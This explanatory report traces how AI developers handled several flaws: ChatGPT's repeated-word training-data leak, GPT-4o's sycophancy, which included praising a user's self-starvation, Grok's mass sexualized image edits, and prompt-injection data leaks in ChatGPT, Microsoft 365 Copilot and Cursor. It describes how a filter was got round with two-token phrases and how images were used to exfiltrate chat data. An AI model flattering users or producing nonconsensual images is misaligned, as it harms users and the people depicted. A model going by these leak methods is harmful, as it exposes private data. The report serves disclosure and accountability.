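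ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users, and the researchers estimated that people had used it for more than a billion hours. As far as they could tell, nobody had noticed how much training data it could reveal. Few people have reason to ask a chatbot to repeat a word hundreds of times, and those who did could not easily tell a memorized passage from an invented one.

### Earlier public reports

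On May 26, BGR's *This bizarre trick broke ChatGPT's computer brain* (2023) described a Reddit user who asked ChatGPT to repeat a single letter and, after a while, got an advertisement for French bulldog puppies. The website Futurism tried other letters and got song chords, religious references and other unrelated text. BGR tried and failed to reproduce the behavior, and its reporter wondered whether OpenAI had already fixed the problem. The article appeared 46 days before Nasr noticed the behavior and 186 days before the paper.

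Breitenbach and Wood (2024) write in *Bye Bye Bye* that engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox had also found, in April 2023, that repeated characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and produce unrelated text. Dropbox published this finding that summer but thought the models had made the text up. According to Nasr and colleagues, several other researchers discovered the same trick in early August and also failed to realize that the output included training data.

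The starting date for the acknowledgment lag therefore depends on how one defines the flaw. It was publicly known by May 26 that repetition could make ChatGPT print unrelated text. The November paper is the first known report that some of this text was memorized. BGR said the advertisement appeared to be from a breeder's website, but it presented the episode as a glitch and offered no evidence that ChatGPT had memorized the page. November 28 is the better starting date for a lag in acknowledging memorization.

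The earlier posts also reduced the benefit of keeping the paper private for 90 days, because anyone who had read them could already use the trick. Only the significance of the output and the most productive words to repeat remained secret.

### Blocking an exploit and fixing a vulnerability

The researchers argued that blocking the repeated-word exploit would not fix the underlying vulnerability, which was that ChatGPT had memorized a great deal of text and users could make it stop acting as an assistant. OpenAI could easily filter out repetitive prompts or train the model to refuse them, but the model would still contain the memorized text, and another exploit could extract it.

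The researchers compared such a filter to a firewall that blocks one SQL injection attack but leaves the website open to others. Unlike SQL injection, memorization had no reliable fix. Removing duplicates from the training data should help, because models memorize repeated passages more easily. Nasr and colleagues tested this on two pairs of open Pythia models, with one model in each pair trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication only slightly reduced the estimated amount of text an attacker could extract. It also made memorized text appear slightly more often. In the smaller pair, such text made up 0.58% of output with deduplication and 0.45% without it. The researchers thought the deduplication had been too crude. Even with a better method, OpenAI would have had to retrain its model, so blocking the exploit first was sensible.

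If OpenAI had only blocked the exploit, other exploits should still have worked, and one appeared to. On December 4, the newsletter AI Week (2023) reported that ChatGPT now refused direct requests to repeat a word many times. When the newsletter's author disguised the request, ChatGPT produced what looked like part of a news article. The author did not check whether that text was memorized, and some of the other output plainly was not.

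Dropbox's evidence is stronger. By January 4, 2024, its engineers had seen OpenAI's filter reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. They tried repeating two-token phrases instead, and GPT-3.5 printed sentences from a software manual, with more than 100 tokens matching the original text. Nasr and colleagues had reported that asking ChatGPT to repeat words of more than one token never revealed training data. OpenAI's filter followed the paper closely, blocking repeated single tokens but not repeated two-token phrases.

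The engineers also got GPT-4 to print verses from the Book of Genesis. The paper had not shown that GPT-4 was vulnerable, and its researchers had believed the attack was specific to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The verses show that the second exploit could make GPT-4 stop doing its task and output memorized text, though they are weak evidence of a privacy problem because they are all over the web.

Dropbox reported its findings on January 24, and by January 29 OpenAI was blocking the longer phrases too. The change mitigated the vulnerability without fixing it, and it probably took only five days because OpenAI was extending a filter it already had.

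### One model, several services

Reporters who tried the attack after publication got conflicting results. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT denied its request, and Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data* reports that the prompts failed. But Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses* reports getting a name and a Skype ID, and Tom's Guide got a man's name and US phone number.

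Neither of the reporters who succeeded says whether the personal details were real. They probably were, since 85.8% of the outputs in the study that seemed to contain personal details contained real ones. If so, the block on ChatGPT was incomplete or had not yet reached every user.

404 Media's failed attempt at the exploit shows that OpenAI had blocked at least one form of it on ChatGPT. But a user would see the same refusal whether or not OpenAI had also dealt with the model's memorization of training data.

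The researchers had run their attack through OpenAI's API, which programmers use to send requests to its models, so the reporters who used ChatGPT were testing a different route. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that GPT-3.5 only repeated the word endlessly when accessed through OpenAI's API, but through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, it broke off and printed random text, as it had for the researchers. GPT-4 blocked the attack.

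The Decoder's test shows that repetition still disrupted the model's output on Azure. The Decoder could not confirm that the resulting text was training data, so the test does not show that the model still leaked it.

OpenAI may have put its protection in surrounding software that Azure customers did not use, rather than in the model itself, or Microsoft may have been running an older version of the model. In either case, a company using GPT-3.5 through Azure could have read about 404 Media's failed attempt and wrongly concluded that its own product was safe. When a model is available through several services, each service needs its own mitigation date.

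Even for OpenAI's own services, the date of the fix is uncertain. Engadget and Tom's Guide say that OpenAI patched the vulnerability on August 30, but that is the day the researchers reported it. Breitenbach and Wood say in one place that OpenAI added its filter after the paper came out, and in another that OpenAI was already filtering by then. The researchers thank OpenAI in the paper for helping to mitigate the vulnerability, so OpenAI had probably made some change before publication.

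### What OpenAI said

OpenAI did not respond to Engadget and did not immediately comment to 404 Media or Dark Reading. CPO Magazine reported that the company had made no public statement about the research.

ChatGPT started showing a warning that flagged requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of OpenAI's rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reports that the written terms prohibited automated data extraction but did not explicitly prohibit repeated words. The warning does not count as an acknowledgment, because it presented the request as a violation by the user and did not mention that ChatGPT could reveal personal details.

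OpenAI discussed memorization in a blog post on January 8, 2024, after The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement. The newspaper's complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI called this "regurgitation" a "rare bug" that it was working to eliminate. It also suggested that the newspaper might have manipulated its prompts and picked the worst results (Fortune, 2024).

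Jane Friedman's *OpenAI hits back at the New York Times* quotes a passage in which OpenAI described memorization as "a rare failure of the learning process" and said it was more common when the same content appeared repeatedly in the training data. OpenAI also said that deliberately making its models regurgitate text was not an appropriate use of them.

"Rare" fairly describes the 0.02% that the researchers measured in ordinary use, but not what an attacker could get for $200. A rule against manipulating the model is unlikely to stop someone looking for private information.

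| Date | Event | Days after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| May 26, 2023 | BGR describes the odd behavior | −186 |
| July 11 | Nasr notices it | −140 |
| July 31 | The researchers recognize memorized text | −120 |
| August 30 | They send OpenAI a draft | −90 |
| November 28 | They publish the paper | 0 |
| January 8, 2024 | OpenAI calls regurgitation a "rare bug" | 41 |
| January 24 | Dropbox reports a second exploit | 57 |
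| January 29 | OpenAI's filter blocks it | 62 |
| March 19 | Dropbox publishes its findings | 112 |

OpenAI therefore took at most 41 days to acknowledge memorization after the paper, or 227 days after BGR's article if the odd behavior counts as the first report. OpenAI had already mentioned the risk in its March 2023 documentation for GPT-4, where it wrote that it had trained the model to refuse some requests related to extracting training data. This shows that OpenAI was aware of the risk, but it did not tell users that ChatGPT was leaking training data.

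There is no known date on which OpenAI acknowledged the repeated-word exploit. The closest thing to an acknowledgment is OpenAI's private confirmation, reported in Dropbox's article, that the later findings were training-data extraction vulnerabilities. OpenAI let Dropbox publish after 55 days, although it had originally asked for 90.

OpenAI may have said little because it was already defending itself against copyright suits. AI companies argue that training on copyrighted work is fair use because their models transform the work instead of copying it, and a model that reproduces its training data weakens that argument. The Decoder asked whether courts would treat the extraction as a security problem or as part of how the system works. When OpenAI published its post, a lawyer for the Times promptly cited it as a concession that the company had used the newspaper's articles to build ChatGPT.

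### Extraction since 2023

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, presented two attacks that undo a model's alignment and used them to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. This considerably extended the 2023 paper, which had described its exploit as specific to one OpenAI model.

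The 2023 exploit also gave an attacker little control over which passages came out. Its discoverers warned that someone might find a way to retrieve chosen material. In their 2025 book-extraction study, Ahmed and colleagues did so for text whose opening they already knew. They gave each model the beginning of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more.

Without a jailbreak, the researchers extracted 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. With a jailbreak, they extracted 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only about 4% from GPT-4.1, which stopped at the end of the first chapter. They used different settings for each model, so these figures are not a ranking of the models by overall risk.

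Most books were much harder to extract. The group tried 11 still in copyright, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. The tests ended in September 2025, so they do not cover later models.

Ahmed and colleagues note that judges in two US copyright cases found AI training could be fair use, partly because the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In a case against OpenAI, a German court ruled that both the text memorized in a model and the text it outputs can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when the study appeared.

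## ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 and Grok's image edits in 2026

Neither ChatGPT's flattery nor Grok's image edits required a specialist attack. In late April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Eight months later, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the edited images publicly.

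OpenAI admitted the problem within three days and began restoring the previous model a day later. xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, at first blamed the users. It took more than two weeks to announce a block on the edits, and the block covered only part of its service.

### The April update

ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated from time to time. OpenAI began releasing a new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

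Users soon complained about the new version's flattery, and some of its replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT praised the hunger of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model pursues people's approval instead of giving them better answers.

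OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the last couple of GPT-4o updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and he promised fixes. The acknowledgment lag for the April update was therefore at most three days. But Altman had mentioned more than one update, so the flattery may have started earlier, which would make the lag for the general tendency longer.

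OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, blaming the flattery on too much attention to short-term user feedback. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" but thought it notable that OpenAI had written about the problem on its news site at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* was harsher, saying the post contained little new information.

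The second explanation, on May 2, was much more detailed. Willison welcomed it and compared it to the reports companies publish after a service goes down.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

The May post explains that OpenAI trains a model by scoring its responses with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI initially believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

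OpenAI's automated tests of the combined update generally looked good too. The company ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release thought the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

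OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticize in hindsight, because the testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. A company that stopped every release over a vague doubt would release very little. But the A/B test was poor evidence against this doubt. Users will probably give good ratings to a model that has learned to please them, so the flaw can look like a success in a test of whether they like the model.

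OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Microsoft's tests of Sydney had a similar gap.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to stop a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. It said it was adding sycophancy tests and might let volunteers try some updates early. It also admitted that it had expected users to find the April update's changes subtle and so had not properly announced them. It said it would announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

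### Rollback as a mitigation

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives along with the user's messages. This reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it started rolling the model back to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

A rollback can be fast because the developer has already trained the older model and knows how it behaves with real users. It helps only if a recent change introduced the flaw. OpenAI could not have fixed prompt injection this way in 2022, because earlier versions of GPT-3 had the same weakness.

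A rollback also takes away whatever the update improved. OpenAI had meant this update to make better use of memory and more recent data. In other cases, a rollback could bring back a vulnerability that the newer version had fixed.

The April rollback mitigated the problem by removing the extra flattery, but OpenAI described the restored model only as "more balanced" and had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that such cases began before the April update. Restoring the earlier model could not have solved those users' problem. OpenAI wrote on April 29 that it was still testing fixes.

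### Grok's image edits

Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter someone's photograph, and it posts the new image publicly. xAI made this easier in a December 2025 update, according to a Reuters report cited in Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk’s Grok AI* (2026). Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that X presented the editing feature to users on December 29.

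Users asked Grok to put women, and sometimes children, in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Interest surged on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their New York Times article, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

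X first responded officially on January 3, after nearly a week of criticism. Its Safety account wrote that X removes illegal content and that people who used Grok to make it would face consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) points out that the post contained no apology for what Grok could do. X referred the BBC to the same post when asked for comment, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

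Zeale also credits xAI with acknowledging "lapses in safeguards", but cites no company statement. The phrase appears to come from a post that Grok generated in reply to a user. Some journalists treated a remorseful message from Grok as an apology, although a user had asked the chatbot to write it.

Grok's posts do not count as acknowledgments by xAI, because a chatbot can write an apology or a defiant refusal to apologize, depending on what the user asks for, and nobody at the company has to approve either. A reader who took Grok's post for a promise from xAI could have believed that engineers were fixing the problem, although the company had announced no fix.

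X introduced its first restriction on January 8 or 9, depending on the source, when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. NBC News found that the account also seemed to have stopped making sexualized images of real people, but that people could still make them in Grok's app, on its website and in a separate tab on X.

On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. According to DW, X also said it would stop Grok's account and the Grok tab on X from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

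The Washington Times (2026) cited reports the next day that the block was not yet working, and TechSpot (2026) cited other reports that it was easy to get around. By January 22, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still allowed users to generate sexual content in private.

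In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform despite the restrictions.

The January 14 announcement is the closest thing to a public acknowledgment, because by stopping Grok's account from making these edits, X implied that the account had been making them. That makes the lag about 16 days, counting from December 29. If an acknowledgment has to describe Grok's behavior as a flaw, there is no known date for one. The lag could also have started earlier, because Grok could edit images before the December update.

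### Estimating the number of images

Conger and colleagues estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualized, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| All images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analyzed | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
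| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether those images were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to help sort its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's count of 12,995 sexualized images in the sample. CCDH multiplied the sexualized share of the sample by the number of images Grok had posted.

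With a sample that large, sampling error would change CCDH's total by only about 30,000 in either direction. CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters much more, because it included people in swimwear or underwear and would have covered Musk's picture of himself. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. The 3 million therefore cannot all be described as nonconsensual edits of real people, but even if a large share were not, the remaining number would still be enormous.

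The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. CCDH's central estimate was about 23,000 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Some images that CCDH classified as sexualized might also not meet a legal definition of abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, nevertheless describes them as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the central estimate as a minimum.

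X had promised to remove illegal content, but removal was slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on January 15. Even after X deleted a post, its image remained accessible to anyone with the direct URL.

### Days for one company, weeks for the other

| Step | ChatGPT | Grok |
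|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | April 24, 2025: OpenAI starts releasing the update | December 29, 2025: X presents the editing feature to users |
| First official statement | Day 3: Altman admits the problem | Day 5: X warns users about illegal content |
| First change | Day 3: OpenAI edits the system prompt | Day 10 or 11: Grok's account restricts images to paying users |
| Main change | Day 4: OpenAI begins the rollback | Day 16: X announces a block on the edits |
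| Detailed explanation | Day 8 | None known |

OpenAI could easily go back to a model it had been using the week before. X also had an easy option, which was to switch off image editing while it worked on a more selective block. The paid-only rule shows that X could limit access to the feature without retraining anything. Technical difficulty therefore explains little of the delay before January 8. It may explain more of what happened afterwards, since stopping some edits is harder than stopping all of them, as the leotards showed.

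xAI may also have had too few people to do that work well. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

Both companies had some commercial reason to do nothing. Users in OpenAI's test had liked the flattering model, and people may stay longer with a chatbot they enjoy. But OpenAI's users still had ChatGPT after the rollback, while X would have had to turn off a feature that was attracting many people. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that X had just had the highest engagement in its history, though he did not mention the images. The first restriction then made image generation a subscriber benefit instead of ending it.

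Vergnolle also cites a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. The engagement figures are consistent with this allegation, but they would look the same if X had simply been slow to act.

The companies also differed on what counts as a flaw. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so it could admit that GPT-4o had violated them. Grok was doing what its users asked, and X treated the result as misuse. Users were responsible for their requests, but xAI had built a tool that would accept such requests about strangers and publish the results, and a rule against misuse did not stop the tool from doing so.

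X could maintain this disagreement more easily because many of the people harmed did not use Grok themselves. The people complaining about ChatGPT were its own users and could switch to another chatbot, but a woman whose photograph someone else had altered could not protect herself by giving up Grok.

OpenAI acted under pressure from users and the press, while X also faced regulators. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X replied in time and introduced the paid-only rule at about the same time. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12, and X announced the wider block two days later. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had become the first countries to block Grok, and The Atlantic was asking X's investors whether they endorsed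 such uses of the chatbot (Futurism, 2026).

The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered, though not whose mattered most. X blocked some images only where they were illegal, which is further evidence that it was responding to the law. X's commercial interest in the feature and its refusal to treat the edits as its own failure explain the delay better than any technical obstacle does.

### Investigations that outlasted the restrictions

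The regulators took much longer to reach conclusions than X took to change Grok. Ofcom planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* reports that the scope of Britain's Online Safety Act limited the investigation to X, so Ofcom could examine how X handled the images but not xAI, the company that had built the model.

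In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duty to protect people from illegal content, setting aside the part about age checks for pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found gaps in those checks, but they were not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected them immediately after Ofcom raised them. As of its October 14 update, Ofcom had reached no decision on the illegal content part of the case.

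The European Commission was investigating X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their assessments and then treat its failures as unexpected.

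### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Grok's image edits also led to a change in European law. The European Commission had proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act in November 2025, before the surge in edited images. When members of the European Parliament later raised the subject of sexual deepfakes, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thought existing laws were enough to secure some compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*.

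Lawmakers agreed to add a ban anyway in May 2026, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as global outrage over Grok. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on July 27. The ban applied from December 2, about 11 months after the images spread.

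The EU ban on nudification apps forbids companies to sell or offer AI systems in the EU for making nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) explains that it also covers systems without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. This second rule matters most for general-purpose chatbots like Grok, whose developers can say they never intended this use. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions abuse detection as one possible safeguard. Developers must have safeguards in place before they release a system, whereas legal deadlines for incident reports start only after something has gone wrong.

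The ban may not cover everything Grok did. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban applies to realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Many of the images in CCDH's count showed people in swimwear or underwear, and some of those might fall outside this definition. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027.

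Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple's App Store and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Virkkunen now said that removing content after the harm was done was "not nearly enough".

That afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day of enforcement is too little to judge the ban, but the Commission's older case against X was also still undecided on December 3. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law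 more than better enforcement of its existing one.

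## Assistants that leaked data after a report, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers privately reported flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the code editor Cursor and xAI's Grok that could leak private data. Unlike Grok's image edits, which appeared in public, a data leak may go unnoticed by the victim, so users depend on whoever finds the flaw and on how the developer responds.

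| | ChatGPT | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cursor | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Early April 2023 | January 2025 | December 15, 2025 | June 3, 2026 |
| First known reply | April 2023 | Unknown | January 15, 2026 | Receipt only, date unknown |
| First public report | By April 14, 2023 | June 11, 2025 | July 14, 2026 | August 20, 2026 |
| Public acknowledgment | None known | About June 11, 2025 | July 15, 2026 | None known |
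| Mitigation or fix | Partial, by December 21, 2023 | May 2025 | July or August 2026 | None known |

### ChatGPT's image leak

In 2023, ChatGPT could display images hosted on other websites. Loading an image sends a request to the site that hosts it, and the request can carry other information. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an attacker could use prompt injection to make ChatGPT put parts of a user's conversation in that request.

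Rehberger told OpenAI about the weakness in early April 2023. Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, published an attack that used the same weakness, and *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) described the attack on April 14. Samoilenko's attack used a single-pixel image, which a victim would have had trouble spotting.

Rehberger had long discussions with OpenAI that month, but the company did not fix the flaw, according to *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. OpenAI meanwhile added web browsing, plugins and custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, each of which Rehberger thought increased the risk.

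To demonstrate this, Rehberger built a GPT called The Thief, which tried to talk users into giving it their email address and password and then sent those credentials to an outside server. He reported it on November 13, according to cur.at, and later wrote that OpenAI closed the report as not applicable two days after he filed it. SecurityWeek reports that Rehberger published the attack on December 12, before OpenAI began mitigating it.

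The mitigation came within nine days. By December 21, ChatGPT's website was checking with an OpenAI server that each picture's address was safe before loading it. Rehberger tried 36 test addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine still got through, so an attacker could have leaked text slowly. The iPhone app did not yet make this check, and the Android app probably didn't either. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found it a bit weird that OpenAI had not blocked all pictures from outside sites.

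OpenAI made no known announcement of the change. Rehberger noticed it when a demonstration that had worked the day before failed, and he could not be sure that OpenAI had intended it as a fix. If OpenAI had said nothing publicly by then, the acknowledgment lag was already 251 days, counting from April 14.

Microsoft stopped the same kind of leak much sooner, so technical difficulty does not explain OpenAI's delay well. Rehberger reported the leak in Bing Chat on April 8, and Microsoft stopped it 68 days later, on June 15, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. Microsoft seems to have let Bing Chat load pictures only from a few of its own addresses. OpenAI may have wanted ChatGPT to keep showing pictures from the rest of the web, which requires checking each address. But it could have turned off outside pictures while it built the check.

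### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs told Microsoft that an attacker could steal this data by sending someone an email. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft finished a patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11 under the name EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

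Only the months of the report and the patch are public, so the patch could have taken from 90 to 150 days. The disclosure window lasted between 131 and 161 days, compared with the customary 90.

Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak under the number CVE-2025-32711, its entry in a public catalog of vulnerabilities. EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft said that nobody had used it in a real attack, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports, and that customers did not need to do anything. It also thanked Aim Labs, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

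*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) already gave the CVE number on June 11, so the acknowledgment lag was probably a day at most. Microsoft could easily admit the flaw by then because it had finished the patch and had no reason to fear helping attackers.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* entry lists no affected version of Copilot, which makes sense for an online service because Microsoft chooses which version its customers use. Customers' security staff can still look up the vulnerability by its official number.

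Microsoft's customers had no warning during the months before the patch. If they had been warned, they might have kept Copilot away from their most sensitive files. Waiting to disclose the flaw seems to have turned out well, but Microsoft can only report the attacks it detected, and others could have found the flaw. Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, meaning it needs no action by the victim. Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and anyone who had followed the ChatGPT leak would have had a good idea where to look.

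The patch closed one way to extract data from Copilot but didn't fix prompt injection. In August 2026, another attack got Copilot to leak a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

### Mindgard and Cursor

Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In December 2025, Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, found that opening a project folder in Cursor on Windows could automatically run a program that an attacker had put there. The program would have the same access as the user, including to source code and the keys to online accounts.

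This flaw was an old kind of programming error with a well-known fix. It did not involve an AI model (The Hacker News, 2026), so the difficulty of fixing language models cannot explain what followed.

| Date | Event | Days after the report |
|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2025 | Mindgard emails its report to Cursor | 0 |
| December 18 | Mindgard asks whether the report arrived | 3 |
| January 13, 2026 | Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor | 29 |
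| January 15 | Cursor's security chief replies, and Mindgard resubmits the report through HackerOne | 31 |
| January 16 | Mindgard disputes an out-of-scope verdict, and HackerOne reopens the report | 32 |
| January 20 | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details | 36 |
| February 16 | Mindgard asks for an update and gets no answer | 63 |
| March 17 | Mindgard writes to Cursor's security chief directly | 92 |
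| June 1 | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish | 168 |
| July 14 | Mindgard publishes full details | 211 |
| July 15 | Cursor responds on its forum | 212 |

Cursor's website promised to acknowledge reports within five business days. Its security chief explained in January that an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private bug bounty program. That accounts for the first month of the delay but not the next six. Cursor was dealing with other researchers during that time, and on February 13 it published an advisory about a different flaw, which the firm Novee had reported and Cursor had fixed.

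Mindgard waited more than twice as long as the usual 90-day deadline in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. In *Cursor 0day*, the firm explained that it could either stay quiet while people wrongly assumed they were safe or publish so that people could protect themselves. It called full disclosure "the nuclear option" and wrote that coordinated disclosure "only works when there is coordination". It also suggested precautions, such as opening unfamiliar projects only on a disposable virtual machine.

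Mindgard stood to gain from the attention, and its post ends by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. Mindgard was also careless in parts of the post. It put the number of new Cursor versions since the report at no fewer than 197 in one place and more than 70 in another, and it speculated without evidence that SpaceX's purchase of Cursor had distracted the company. But Cursor confirmed the flaw, so the main claim does not depend on Mindgard's account.

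The Hacker News found that Mindgard had last tested the flaw on April 30, on version 3.2.16, and had not checked any later version before publishing. Users could not tell from Mindgard's post whether the version they had in July was vulnerable.

A Cursor spokesperson first told Dark Reading "we are addressing this", according to *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (Rudra, 2026). On July 15, Cursor wrote in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that the flaw was outside the scope of its bug bounty program because customers decide which projects to open. It noted that the attack worked only on Windows and only if the folder already contained the malicious program. It recommended an optional setting called Workspace Trust but did not mention a fix. Cursor also admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner".

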